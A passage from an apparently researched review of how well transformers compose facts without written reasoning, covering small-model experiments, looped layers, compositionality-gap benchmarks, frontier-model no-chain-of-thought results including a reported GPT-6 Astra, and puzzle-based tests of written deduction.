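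Neither study varied these differences one at a time. Duration probably accounts for part of the gap, since accuracy on months rose from 54% to 86% as the number of people in training grew from 2,500 to 50,000. It is harder to explain the results on majors that way, because accuracy stayed near chance even with millions of samples. An ordinary transformer can therefore learn a form of comparison that transfers, but it may not do so if it learns the facts first and the task afterwards.

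Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar weakness in the 2023 version of GPT-4. It gave the correct birth dates for the celebrities in the test 99% of the time, but when it compared the dates without writing them out, it was right for 71.1% of pairs born between 1900 and 1950 and 52.3% of pairs born between 1900 and 1910. They suggest that its training data contained fewer examples from that decade. Dates within one decade may also be harder to compare because they are closer together.

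### Which hop transfers

A two-hop question can also combine an in-distribution fact with an out-of-distribution one. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested every combination in a world like that of Wang and colleagues. After the model mastered new combinations of in-distribution facts, it slowly learned to answer questions whose first fact was out-of-distribution, but it never learned to answer those whose second fact was.

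A follow-up experiment left certain in-distribution facts out of the second hop in training but kept them as first hops. The model failed on questions that needed those facts as second hops, so training on them as first hops was not enough. Its other answers were unaffected.

Causal masking explains why the first hop is easier. When the model processes "Barack, wife", it has no access to later tokens such as "year of birth", so its internal state is the same whether the question has one hop or two. Learning the atomic fact therefore also trains the first hop, which is why Ye and colleagues consider the transfer illusory. The transfer was also fragile, appearing when 80% of the atomic facts were in-distribution but not when 50% or 30% were.

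Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied what the upper layers learn from a fact seen alone (an atomic fact). The model has already found the answer by layer 5, so the upper layers only have to pass it to the output. To check this, the researchers used a linear formula to predict the last layer's state from layer 5's. The predictions were almost perfect for atomic facts but much less accurate for two-hop questions, where the upper layers still have to do a lookup.

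The researchers then trained only the upper layers on the out-of-distribution facts, presenting each fact as the kind of internal states those layers receive during the second hop. Accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially, even though this training included no two-hop examples. This is stronger evidence than the logit lens can provide, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the model then failed less often.

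### The same failure in English sentences

All of these composition experiments use bare symbols. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in English in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They gave each of 100,000 invented people a friend and an enemy, which allows questions such as the birthday of someone's friend. During pretraining, one group of people appeared in statements that combined facts, and the other appeared only in ordinary biographies.

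Karmim and colleagues compared nine ways of adding training data. With the best method, the model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about people in the first group who were left out of the later question training. For the second group, two-hop accuracy was 1% or 2% with every method, although the model trained with the best method correctly answered 82% of one-hop questions about them.

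The form of the combined statements also mattered. Statements that named the friend showed the models each step but did not teach them to skip it, and accuracy stayed at 2% when these statements were used alone. Statements that omitted the name raised accuracy to 54% in English and 71% in a more compact notation.

Even the 76% may not reflect a general skill. Three-hop accuracy stayed at about 1%, and Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations about particular people. They conclude that a model must see people in combined contexts during pretraining before it can reason about them in this way. Changing the architecture, and later the format of the facts, produced exceptions.

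### Running the same layers again

If the second hop fails because the upper layers lack a copy of the fact, one remedy is to make the upper and lower layers identical. Wang and colleagues tried this by giving layers 5 to 8 the same weights as layers 1 to 4. The model did begin to compose out-of-distribution facts, though much later than in-distribution ones. Zhang and colleagues used the same design and measured each combination:

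| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary transformer | Shared layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | In-distribution | about 100% | 100% |
| Out-of-distribution | In-distribution | improves late in training | 97% |
| In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | near chance | 97% |
| Out-of-distribution | Out-of-distribution | near chance | 84% |

On natural-language data drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts, the shared-layer model still got 66% of questions with two out-of-distribution facts right.

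To separate the effect of sharing weights from that of extra depth, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, compared a block of four layers run one, two, four or eight times with an ordinary 8-layer transformer, which does as much computation as the block run twice. The block never composed out-of-distribution facts when run once, but two runs were enough. The 8-layer transformer also never composed them, so the improvement came from reusing the weights rather than from the extra depth.

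Kohli and colleagues also trained looped models on progressively longer chains. One model needed more than 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four hops, then reached 19 hops with few additional steps, which suggests that it had learned an operation it could repeat. Models that ran the block six times learned chains of up to 13 hops, and models that ran it eight times learned up to 16. That is about two hops per run, so the number of hops did not appear to double with each run, as it can when the facts are in the prompt.

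Extra runs at test time let some models follow longer chains than they were trained on. One model trained with eight runs on chains of up to 12 hops could follow chains of 19. But too many runs made the answers worse, a problem known as overthinking. As runs were added, the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer grew and then shrank, and its peak was lower for longer chains. The longer chains used only in-distribution facts, so the experiment tested length and unfamiliar facts separately.

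### Changing only the training data

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, kept the ordinary transformer and changed its training data. They noticed that nothing in the usual data links "Michelle" as an answer to "Michelle" as part of a question, so they added examples in which the model is given the name of a bridge entity and must output the same name. In a very simple setting, with one kind of relation for each hop, models then answered nearly all two-hop questions correctly, even though their training data contained no two-hop examples.

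The models used a shortcut. Lin and colleagues analysed a one-layer model that gives every token equal attention. This model amounts to a table of scores, with a row for each token it can read and a column for each possible answer. It adds up the rows for the tokens in the question and picks the answer with the highest total.

1. The row for "Michelle" must give high scores to "Michelle", because of the repetition examples, and to "1964", because of the fact about her birth.
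2. The row for "Barack" must give a high score to "Michelle".
3. Training favours tables whose rows share structure (formally, a small nuclear norm). Barack's row therefore comes to resemble Michelle's and also gives "1964" a raised score.
4. The token for "year of birth" raises the scores of all years, and "1964" wins.

The model has associated Barack directly with 1964 and never uses Michelle as an intermediate step. Lin and colleagues proved that, in this simple setting, the model answers every two-hop question correctly with the repetition examples and none correctly without them.

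A direct association doesn't distinguish between the relations a question could ask about. Accuracy fell steadily as the number of first relations per entity rose to nine, each leading to a different answer. This happened in GPT-2 and in small models built like Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma. A correct answer to an unseen two-hop question therefore doesn't prove that the model reasoned in two steps.

*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) builds on the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. In "Barack, wife, year of birth", the second position comes to represent Michelle, and the third holds the relation that the upper layers need. Venuto and Venuto therefore showed the model every atomic fact a second time with a meaningless placeholder in front, for example "placeholder, Michelle, year of birth" with the answer 1964. This puts Michelle and the relation in the same positions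 as in the second hop. The model still never saw an out-of-distribution fact in a two-hop example.

In a world of 200 entities and 20 relations, the ordinary 8-layer transformer eventually answered all the out-of-distribution questions correctly. Without the extra format, it had stayed near zero. Venuto and Venuto then removed one ingredient at a time:

- When only out-of-distribution facts appeared in the new format, the model failed on out-of-distribution questions, so the right position is not enough.
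- When all in-distribution facts but only some out-of-distribution facts appeared in it, the model succeeded on only part of the out-of-distribution questions.
- When the training data had no two-hop examples, the model failed even on in-distribution questions.

Their explanation is that the in-distribution facts connect the new format to the two-hop examples. The model learns from these facts that both require the same lookup, which also helps it with out-of-distribution facts in the new format. This remains a hypothesis, because they measured accuracy but did not examine the trained model's internals. It fits the ablations, and the model probably isn't relying on Lin and colleagues' shortcut. When Venuto and Venuto used repetition examples without two-hop examples in their own world, accuracy was zero.

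In the original world of 2,000 entities, out-of-distribution accuracy began to rise, but training ended before it reached 100%. Venuto and Venuto expect that more training would get it there, but they lacked the computing power to check. The larger model failed completely when only some of the out-of-distribution facts were in the new format.

### Architecture or training data

Wang and colleagues blamed the architecture, because an ordinary transformer cannot share stored facts between layers, while Karmim and colleagues blamed a lack of exposure during pretraining. Both explanations are partly right, because the architecture requires a second copy of each fact and the training data determine whether the model acquires that copy.

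Venuto and Venuto showed that an ordinary transformer can compose facts it has only seen separately, at least in a small world. But their method requires showing the model each fact in a special format, and facts not shown in that format did not reliably benefit. Shared layers make every fact available for both hops at once. More of the usual data, larger models and longer training did not help with out-of-distribution facts, so scale alone is unlikely to fix the problem if a model's training text has the same gaps.

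These experiments cannot show how large those gaps are in real text. A well-known fact appears in thousands of sentences, some of which use it as the second step of an inference, while an obscure one may appear only once. If the mechanism is the same in large models, they should combine famous facts well and obscure facts badly. The invented facts are also random, so a model that lacks the right one has no clues to guess it from, whereas a model trained on real text can often guess a person's nationality or profession from the name. The placeholder method also requires every question to have the same three positions, which English sentences don't have.

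The failures on out-of-distribution facts occurred when models had to recall the facts from their weights and answer in a single forward pass. A model can avoid these failures by writing out the bridge entity. A model that checks a written argument has the premises in its prompt, so it doesn't need a second copy of them in its weights.

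## Tests of models answering without written reasoning

Researchers test whether large language models share the small models' weakness by asking a trained model a multi-hop question and requiring it to answer immediately, without written steps.

### The compositionality gap

A wrong answer to a multi-hop question may only mean that the model lacks one of the facts. Ofir Press and colleagues therefore also asked models each single-hop part on its own, and used the results to define the compositionality gap:

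gap = (questions with every part right but the whole wrong) / (questions with every part right)

The gap is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those for which it knows each of the separate facts needed. For example, a model may know that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that Yoko Ono was his wife, yet fail to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, report that Press and colleagues found a significant gap in several models. The gap can widen when a question links more facts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, on questions with up to four hops. Their counts give a gap of 41% at two hops and 59% at both three and four.

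The gap can be too small or too large. A model may answer a multi-hop question correctly without combining any facts, which makes the gap too small. It may also answer a single-hop question correctly once and wrongly the next time, which can make the gap too large because unreliable recall is counted as a failure to combine facts.

### Questions without shortcuts

A model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born could correctly answer "the United States" without working out that the year was 1984. Her name often appears near "United States" in text, and the United States is a good guess for any question about a host country. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tried to remove both shortcuts.

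They first checked the questions that Press and colleagues had used. For 85% of them, the starting name and the answer appeared together in at least one document in a single public training corpus. For questions about the capital of a celebrity's country, the figure was 100%.

Yang and colleagues then built a new set of 7,232 two-hop questions. They kept a question only if its starting name and its answer never appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. When they tested a model, they left out questions that it could answer even without the starting name, and answers in which it wrote down the bridge entity. Their score is the share of the remaining questions that a model gets right when it knows both parts, which is 1 minus the compositionality gap. Two of the best models of 2024 scored as follows:

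| Bridge entity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| A country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| A year | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| All questions | 8.4% | 7.6% |

The overall scores are low because the bridge is a year in 96% of the questions. The same models would have scored far better on a set with more questions whose bridge is a country, so a single rate for "multi-hop reasoning" is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of questions. GPT-4o scored 92.8% when it wrote out its reasoning, so it had the knowledge it needed.

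Yang and colleagues suspect that models do better when the intermediate answer is a country because training text more often presents facts about a country together. That would fit the experiments with small models, which could use a fact as the second hop only if they had seen it used that way in training. But the set contains only 166 country questions, and 138 of them start from a university. A model may associate a university so closely with its country that finding the country hardly counts as a separate step.

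Some of the failures on years seem to begin in the first hop. Yang and colleagues examined the internal states of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on questions for which it could recall both facts separately. They could read the bridge entity from those states more often when it was a country than when it was a year. The model could give the year when asked directly, but it often did not retrieve it while working on a longer question.

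The filter is only approximate for commercial models, because outsiders cannot search their training text. OLMo 7B's training text is public, so Yang and colleagues could check every sequence in its training data. They found 110 usable cases in which the model could recall both facts, and in 13 of these it answered the combined question correctly at some point during training. In 12 of the 13, it learned the separate facts before the combined answer. Two-hop recall without shortcuts therefore occurs, though rarely in a model of this size.

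### Where the second hop goes wrong

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) examined six open models with 32 to 80 layers for signs that a model finds the bridge entity too late to use it in the second hop.

Using a technique called Patchscopes, they took the list of numbers at one position in one layer, inserted it into a second prompt in place of the letter "x", and let the model continue. The second prompt contained short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, which led the model to describe whatever the inserted list represented. For example, if the model described John Lennon, the list represented him.

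Researchers could read the bridge entity (here, John Lennon) at the last token of "the performer of Imagine" in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether its final answer was right. In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, the bridge first appeared around layer 27 when the model answered correctly. The final answer appeared at the end of the question around layer 31. The bridge also came before the final answer in the small models trained from scratch.

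Biran and colleagues then tried a method they call back-patching. They copied the state at one position from a later layer back into an earlier one and continued the pass from there, so that the model could use its earlier layers again. They applied this to questions that a model had answered incorrectly although it could state both facts. For up to 66% of these questions, some choice of layers produced the right answer.

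That figure is an upper bound, because a question counted as fixed if any pair of layers worked, and the right pair would not be known in advance. The evidence on timing is also mixed, since the bridge entity appeared later in failed cases than in successful ones in four of the six models, by three layers at most, and slightly earlier in the other two. Still, back-patching resembles recurrent depth applied by hand, and its partial success suggests that many of these models had the second fact in layers the computation had already passed.

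Longer chains may not follow this order. With the same technique, Liu and colleagues found that the final answer to a four-hop question can become readable before the first bridge entity does. In Llama 3 8B, the answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average and the bridge at layer 5.6. On two-hop questions the expected order held, with the bridge at layer 4.6 and the answer at 10.1. They propose that the model first recalls many facts connected with the words in the question, and later layers pick out the one that fits. If so, a model can reach a correct answer by association without completing every hop. Their evidence comes from only two small models.

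### New facts and old ones

To rule out shortcuts, Balesni and colleagues invented 693 pairs of linked facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and fine-tuned four models on them, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included questions that required combining both facts, along with the answers, to teach the models to combine facts. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts, each in 30 wordings. The researchers then tested whether the models could combine these facts, for example to say where Russ's spouse was born.

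All four models learned the separate facts and could usually combine them in writing. Without written steps, they did no better than chance.

Balesni and colleagues tested whether models fail because fine-tuning puts the second fact in too early a layer. They trained the first facts into layers 0 to 12 of Llama 3 8B and the second facts into layers 12 to 24. Accuracy stayed near chance, so having the facts in the right order isn't enough. They suggest that the model represents Hay one way when it is about to output the name and another way when it uses the name to look something up. Work on small models by Zhang and colleagues supports this, since they made the second hop succeed by training the upper layers on the kind of internal states those layers actually receive.

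A model could, however, sometimes combine a new fact with one it already knew. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B about 20 facts at a time about fictional people, for example that someone's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked who created that person's favourite language, a question the model could answer only by using what it already knew about Scala's creator. The model could state more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions. If it succeeded only when it knew both facts, it answered about 30% of the questions for which it knew both.

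Balesni and colleagues found this result surprising and left the explanation open. The order of the facts may explain it, since the new fact always came first and the old one second. Ye and colleagues' small models could also combine an unfamiliar first fact with a familiar second one, but not the reverse. The creator of Scala had probably appeared in many contexts in Llama 3 8B's training data before the fictional person did. Balesni and colleagues did not test this explanation by putting an old fact first and a new one second.

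The models also sometimes combined two new facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The same-document result is weak evidence of composition, because the model may simply have learned from the document to associate Russ with Showing. The prompt result matters more for verification, because a verifier usually has the premises in its prompt.

### Ordering two events and ordering four

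None of these studies shows whether the same models are better at comparison. Yang and colleagues left out comparison questions because a model that guesses will get a two-way question right half the time. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) includes them in a test of 390 questions about the dates of historical events.

The test deals with shaky memories by means of a "double gate". A question counts only if the model passes both checks:

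1. For every fact involved, the model answers correctly in several different wordings.
2. The model correctly answers every sub-question of the main question when asked it separately.

Yu and colleagues then report the share of the remaining questions that the model gets wrong. The check on wordings removed 15% to 44% of the questions that had passed the check on sub-questions. Earlier studies would have counted those questions as fair tests of composition.

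Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave these results:

| Task | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Say which of two events came first | 0 of 17 |
| Say which of four events came after a given one | 5 of 13 |
| Say which of four events fell between two others | 7 of 17 |
| Put four events in order | 13 of 14 |

Yu and colleagues describe the last row as a chain of depth 4, but their "depth" counts facts, not dependent steps. The model can look up four dates independently, just as it can look up two, so the failure need not be one of multi-hop reasoning. Ranking the events is the harder part, because four events form six pairs and one misplaced event makes the whole ranking wrong.

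The contrast is also less clear than the percentages suggest. The two-event questions were easy because the events were more than 50 years apart. Random guessing would get half of these questions right but only one ranking in 24, so failing 13 of 14 rankings is about what guessing would produce. A model with a true failure rate of 16% would still get all 17 cases right about one time in twenty.

The prompt asked for one to four sentences of reasoning before each answer, which gave the models some room to work in writing and would tend to raise their scores. But a language model graded the answers strictly. When one of the researchers checked 225 of its decisions on three other models, it had accepted only 56% of the answers the researcher considered correct. The true failure rates are therefore probably lower than the reported ones.

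Even so, missing knowledge does not fully explain why Qwen3-8B failed to rank events, because it failed only 4% of the ranking questions with its full reasoning mode on. The dates were available, but the model could not sort them in a few sentences. A model that reliably compares two items may therefore still be unreliable when a task requires many comparisons at once.

Yu and colleagues also ran a small test of actual chaining on Qwen2.5-7B, an older model of similar size, using facts about invented families and places that were all given in the prompt. In the four question types with more than one usable case, the model failed 63% to 92% of the questions whose parts it could answer. Each type had only 6 to 12 such cases, but the failures at least show that putting the facts in the prompt is not enough to make a small model good at chaining them.

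Training can reduce the failures. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding correct answers to questions at depths 2 and 4, and its failure rate at depth 4 fell from 70% to 25%. At depth 8, which was not included in the training, the rate fell only from 81% to 74%. The training set has exactly as many questions at depths 2 and 4 as the benchmark does, so the test may have reused questions the model was trained on. The result at depth 8 is therefore the better measure of a general skill.

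### Adding facts and chaining them

Addition shows the difference between parallel and serial work more clearly. To add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died, a model can look up 92 and 76 independently and combine them at the end, as in a comparison. But to name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, the model has to finish the sum before it can look up the element.

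The researcher Leo Gao proposed both questions in January 2023, when he expected language models to go on struggling with such combinations unless they could reason in writing. Three years later, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then among the leading models, answered the first correctly in all 128 attempts. On the second, Gemini was right about 80% of the time and Opus never was. Larger sets of questions with the same two forms gave a similar picture:

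| Task, answering immediately | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Add two recalled numbers | 89% | 86% |
| Name the element whose atomic number is the sum | 36% | 7% |

Gemini scored 53 percentage points lower on questions with the extra lookup, and Opus scored 78 points lower. The sets draw on nearly the same facts, so the lookup accounts for most of the difference. The lookup isn't hard on its own, since Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of single-hop questions correctly in a related test that included naming elements by their atomic numbers.

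That related test chained well-known facts over two to four hops. A two-hop example is "What element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" A model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5%.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 10% | 4% | near chance |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 31% | 7% | near chance |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 60% | 34% | near chance |

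Models therefore improved between 2023 and 2025, but the gains disappeared quickly as chains got longer. Models were also better at adding N recalled numbers than at following N hops, though by less than the theory might suggest. Performance on addition also fell as the list grew, but more gradually. When Gemini added six numbers, 75% of its totals were within 10 of the correct one, and a typical total was nearly 300.

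Gemini's scores need some caution because some of its written reasoning could have gone unreported. Users cannot switch this reasoning off, so the test used a workaround and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. The near-chance results at four hops suggest that unreported reasoning was uncommon, since a model that wrote out its steps should have managed four hops as well.

The scores for Gemini and Opus 4 also depend on filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. The numbers carry no information about the answer, but each one adds a position at which the model can compute. Without filler, Gemini's scores fell to 46% at two hops and 18% at three. Filler allows more parallel computation but adds no layers, much like the blank padding tokens in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction.

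Moving the facts into the prompt made a larger difference. When the prompt contained a table for each hop and repeated both the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 followed two and three hops perfectly and four hops more than 75% of the time. With stored facts, it had done worse than Opus 4, which was right only 31% of the time at two hops. This agrees with the explanation from the small models.

### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

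Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* ("no-CoT" means without chain of thought), measured progress over a much wider range of tasks. Their suite, Think Fast, has 43 benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge. They estimated how long people need for each question and fitted a curve to each model's success rate. A model's time horizon is how long people need for questions that the model gets right 50% of the time.

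Ward and colleagues found that this horizon had doubled about once a year since 2019 and was about three minutes for GPT-5.5, the leading model in their study. At that pace, it would reach about seven minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and it was far ahead of the trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports results on 37 of the benchmarks. These are some of the scores, all without written reasoning:

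| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| N-hop lookup | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| Sally-Anne (who believes what) | 59% | 99% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen | 3% | 15% |

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, which left too few failures to fit a curve, so the paper adds ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours and assumes that Astra would score zero on them. The estimate depends heavily on this assumption. Without the imaginary benchmarks, the same calculation gives 2.5 hours, so the individual scores are better evidence than the horizon.

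On N-hop lookup, Astra made no mistakes even at ten hops. The prompt probably contains the links, since Astra does much worse on questions that chain four or five recalled facts. If so, pointer doubling could cover ten hops in as few as five layers, according to Sanford and colleagues' formula. GPT-5.5 presumably has many more layers than that and still scored only 63%, so it probably had enough layers but lacked a good method for the task.

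Each step in a lookup chain determines the next, but the solver of a hard sudoku or KenKen may have to try a number, follow its consequences until something conflicts, and then go back. KenKen is a number grid like sudoku, with arithmetic conditions on groups of cells. Pointer doubling doesn't help with this kind of search, and neither does having every clue in the prompt. Astra's perfect scores show that it can follow long, regular chains, but not that it can carry out every kind of deduction in one pass.

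Filler tokens, which give a model more room for parallel work, still helped Astra on some tasks. Adding 500 of them raised its score in competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. Its score in N-hop lookup was already perfect without them.

### Recalled facts in longer chains

A separate experiment tested Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 new questions, so neither model could have memorised the answers. Most of the questions require chaining facts from memory. Both models had to begin each response with the answer, and OpenAI's software reported zero reasoning tokens for every response. Each model answered each question at least 20 times.

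Four of the questions form a series of increasing length. Each concerns a city whose airport bears an inventor's name. The model has to count the letters in that inventor's surname and give the element with that atomic number. The first question names the city, and each later question adds a lookup by replacing a name with a description.

| Starting point of the question | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
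|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 30% | 100% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 0% | 70% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 4% | 62% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 0% | 20% |

The chains have three, four, five and six steps, counting the airport's namesake as one lookup. Astra is clearly better than Sol at each length, but it too becomes unreliable as the chain grows. The difference between 70% and 62% is within the noise of 50 runs. A leading model would almost certainly get each added fact right if asked for it alone, so lack of knowledge can't account for the fall from 100% to 20%.

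Another question asked for the surname of a famous physicist whose first name starts with the first three letters of the English word for the grain used to make sake. Astra answered correctly in all 20 runs and Sol in none. Astra still made no mistakes when the question described sake as the national drink of a country, and the country by its flag. Both models failed every time to decode a message in an unfamiliar cipher.

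These results give a good idea of what Astra can do, but they don't measure its average ability. Running one question 50 times shows how reliably a model answers that question, not how well it would answer others. Some chains may also contain an unnoticed shortcut, such as a river that a model associates directly with one capital.

### The dispute over recurrent depth

Astra's improvement on chained facts would be expected if it runs some of its layers more than once, a technique called recurrent depth. Following an earlier report in the technology publication The Information, Kahn (2026) wrote in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* that OpenAI had used the technique in part of the model. Several OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited its use. OpenAI has not published the design, so outsiders cannot confirm the details.

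Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, stated that the computational depth of the company's current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Depth here means the total number of layers a token passes through, counting repeats. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, for instance, a model that ran 50 distinct layers four times would be within that range. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* infers from the statement that Astra uses three or four loops, but this is only a guess.

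*Recurrent kv cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* tests models on series of simple assignments, such as adding 3 to d and then adding a to d. The model must immediately give the final value of d. The number of steps at which Astra succeeds half the time is about four times that of GPT-5.6 Sol and seven times that of GPT-4. This improvement is much larger than a twofold increase in depth would produce if serial ability simply grew with depth.

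Looping could explain this because it makes every layer's skills and stored facts available again in each run. Kohli and colleagues found that this reuse, rather than extra depth, let small models compose unfamiliar facts.

Astra's abilities could also come mainly from better training methods and data, in which case the reports exaggerate the importance of its architecture. Looping is an old idea, and its benefits have been useful but modest. In comparisons at equal computation, looped models needed about 7% to 18% less training computation to reach the same average prediction error. Looping does not appear to increase the number of facts a model can store. Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with no loops and up to twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4.

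But a modest overall saving doesn't rule out a large effect on composition. Average prediction error covers all kinds of text, and few words in ordinary text depend on an unstated chain of facts, so the gains that shared layers brought in small models would barely change the average.

Astra's scores don't show whether looping or training caused its improvement either. It improved greatly on tasks with many dependent steps, as expected if looping were the cause. But it also rose from 64% to 89% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that depend heavily on knowledge, while its sudoku score hardly changed. Finding out would require training two large models on the same data, one with loops and one without, and comparing them on questions that require recalling a chain of facts. If looping is the cause, one should not expect ordinary transformers to match Astra's results, even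 if they match it on other tests. If training is the cause, other developers could achieve the same results with their existing designs.

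## Tests of logical deduction with written reasoning

In ordinary use, a model can write out its steps before it answers, so it isn't limited to what it can compute in a single forward pass. It can still choose the wrong steps or make a mistake in one of them. Since late 2024, developers have also trained "reasoning models", largely by rewarding correct results. These models write at length before they answer, and findings about older models that wrote only a few lines of reasoning may not hold for them.

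### Multiplication and pattern matching in 2023

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which predates that change, is the best-known early evidence that writing out steps is not enough. It tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three tasks: multiplying long numbers, solving logic grid puzzles, and picking numbers with the largest possible sum from a list, where no two can be adjacent in the list. It represented each problem as a graph of elementary operations. For 7 × 49, the graph contains the one-digit products, the carry and the sums. A graph's depth is the length of its longest chain of operations in which each depends on the one before.

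GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and ChatGPT 55%. On all three tasks, accuracy fell to almost zero as the problems grew. After fine-tuning on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, GPT-3 was almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones. Training on worked solutions that showed every intermediate step led to the same result. Dziri and colleagues also kept training long after accuracy had levelled off to see whether grokking would occur, as it does in small models, but it did not.

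They concluded that the models match patterns instead of carrying out the procedure. Parts of an answer can be right without the procedure. For example, the last digit of 7 × 49 depends only on 7 × 9. To predict which parts a model might get right this way, they used relative information gain:

(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y)

Here Y is a part of the answer, X is a part of the question, and H measures uncertainty. The value is 1 if X alone determines Y and 0 if X gives no information about Y. For example, it is 1 when Y is the last digit of a product and X is the last digits of the two factors. The models learned such patterns and got those digits right in answers that were otherwise wrong. Dziri and colleagues argue that a model solves a new problem in much the same way, by reusing pieces of computation from its training.

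If that explanation were complete, models should keep failing on problems larger than those in their training data. Later researchers kept using the grid puzzles, which makes it possible to check this prediction over time.

### A grid puzzle with six clues

Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, generated 1,000 grid puzzles of 25 sizes. One of the small ones has three houses in a row, numbered from left to right. Arnold, Eric and Peter live in them. One of the three drinks milk, one tea and one water, and their hobbies are cooking, gardening and photography. The clues amount to this:

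1. Arnold isn't in house 1.
2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer isn't in house 1.
4. The cook lives immediately to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker isn't in house 2.

The milk drinker has a neighbour on the left (clue 4) and so cannot live in house 1. Clue 6 rules out house 2, so the milk drinker lives in house 3, which is Eric's by clue 2. The cook is therefore in house 2. The photographer isn't in house 1, so Eric must be the photographer, and the person in house 1 gardens. Arnold isn't in house 1 either, and Eric has house 3, so Arnold lives in house 2 and drinks water. Peter therefore lives in house 1 and drinks tea.

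Almost every step uses the result of an earlier one, so solving the puzzle requires composition. Checking a finished grid takes only one comparison per clue. N houses with M attributes have (N!)ᴹ possible arrangements, which comes to 216 for this puzzle and about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for six houses with six attributes. Many of the larger puzzles also require trial and error, as hard sudokus do.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the test without special training in reasoning, solved 36.2% of the puzzles overall and 1% of the largest. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, solved 81.0%, though Lin, Le Bras and colleagues ran it three times and took the best result. DeepSeek-R1 solved 78.7%. Reasoning models also did worse as the puzzles grew, but their accuracy collapsed only at much larger sizes. Their long written reasoning made the difference. Increasing model size did not produce a similar gain,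 as Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights solved only 32.6%.

The benchmark's official leaderboard is of little use for judging the models of late 2026. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) reports that the best score listed in June was 91.7%, by o3-mini, a model from January 2025. The same paper reached 97.9% by having a language model with only 24 billion weights translate each puzzle into a formal description, which a conventional search program then solved. This shows that reading the clues is not what makes these puzzles hard, but it doesn't measure how well the small model deduces, because the search program did the deduction.

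### The Illusion of Thinking and its critics

The next dispute was about reasoning models. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and others on four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves and 10 disks take 1,023. The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list.

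Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then dropped to almost zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 disks, but with 8 its reasoning almost never contained a correct solution. Near the puzzle size at which accuracy collapsed, the models also began to write less reasoning, although most were well below their output limits. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help.

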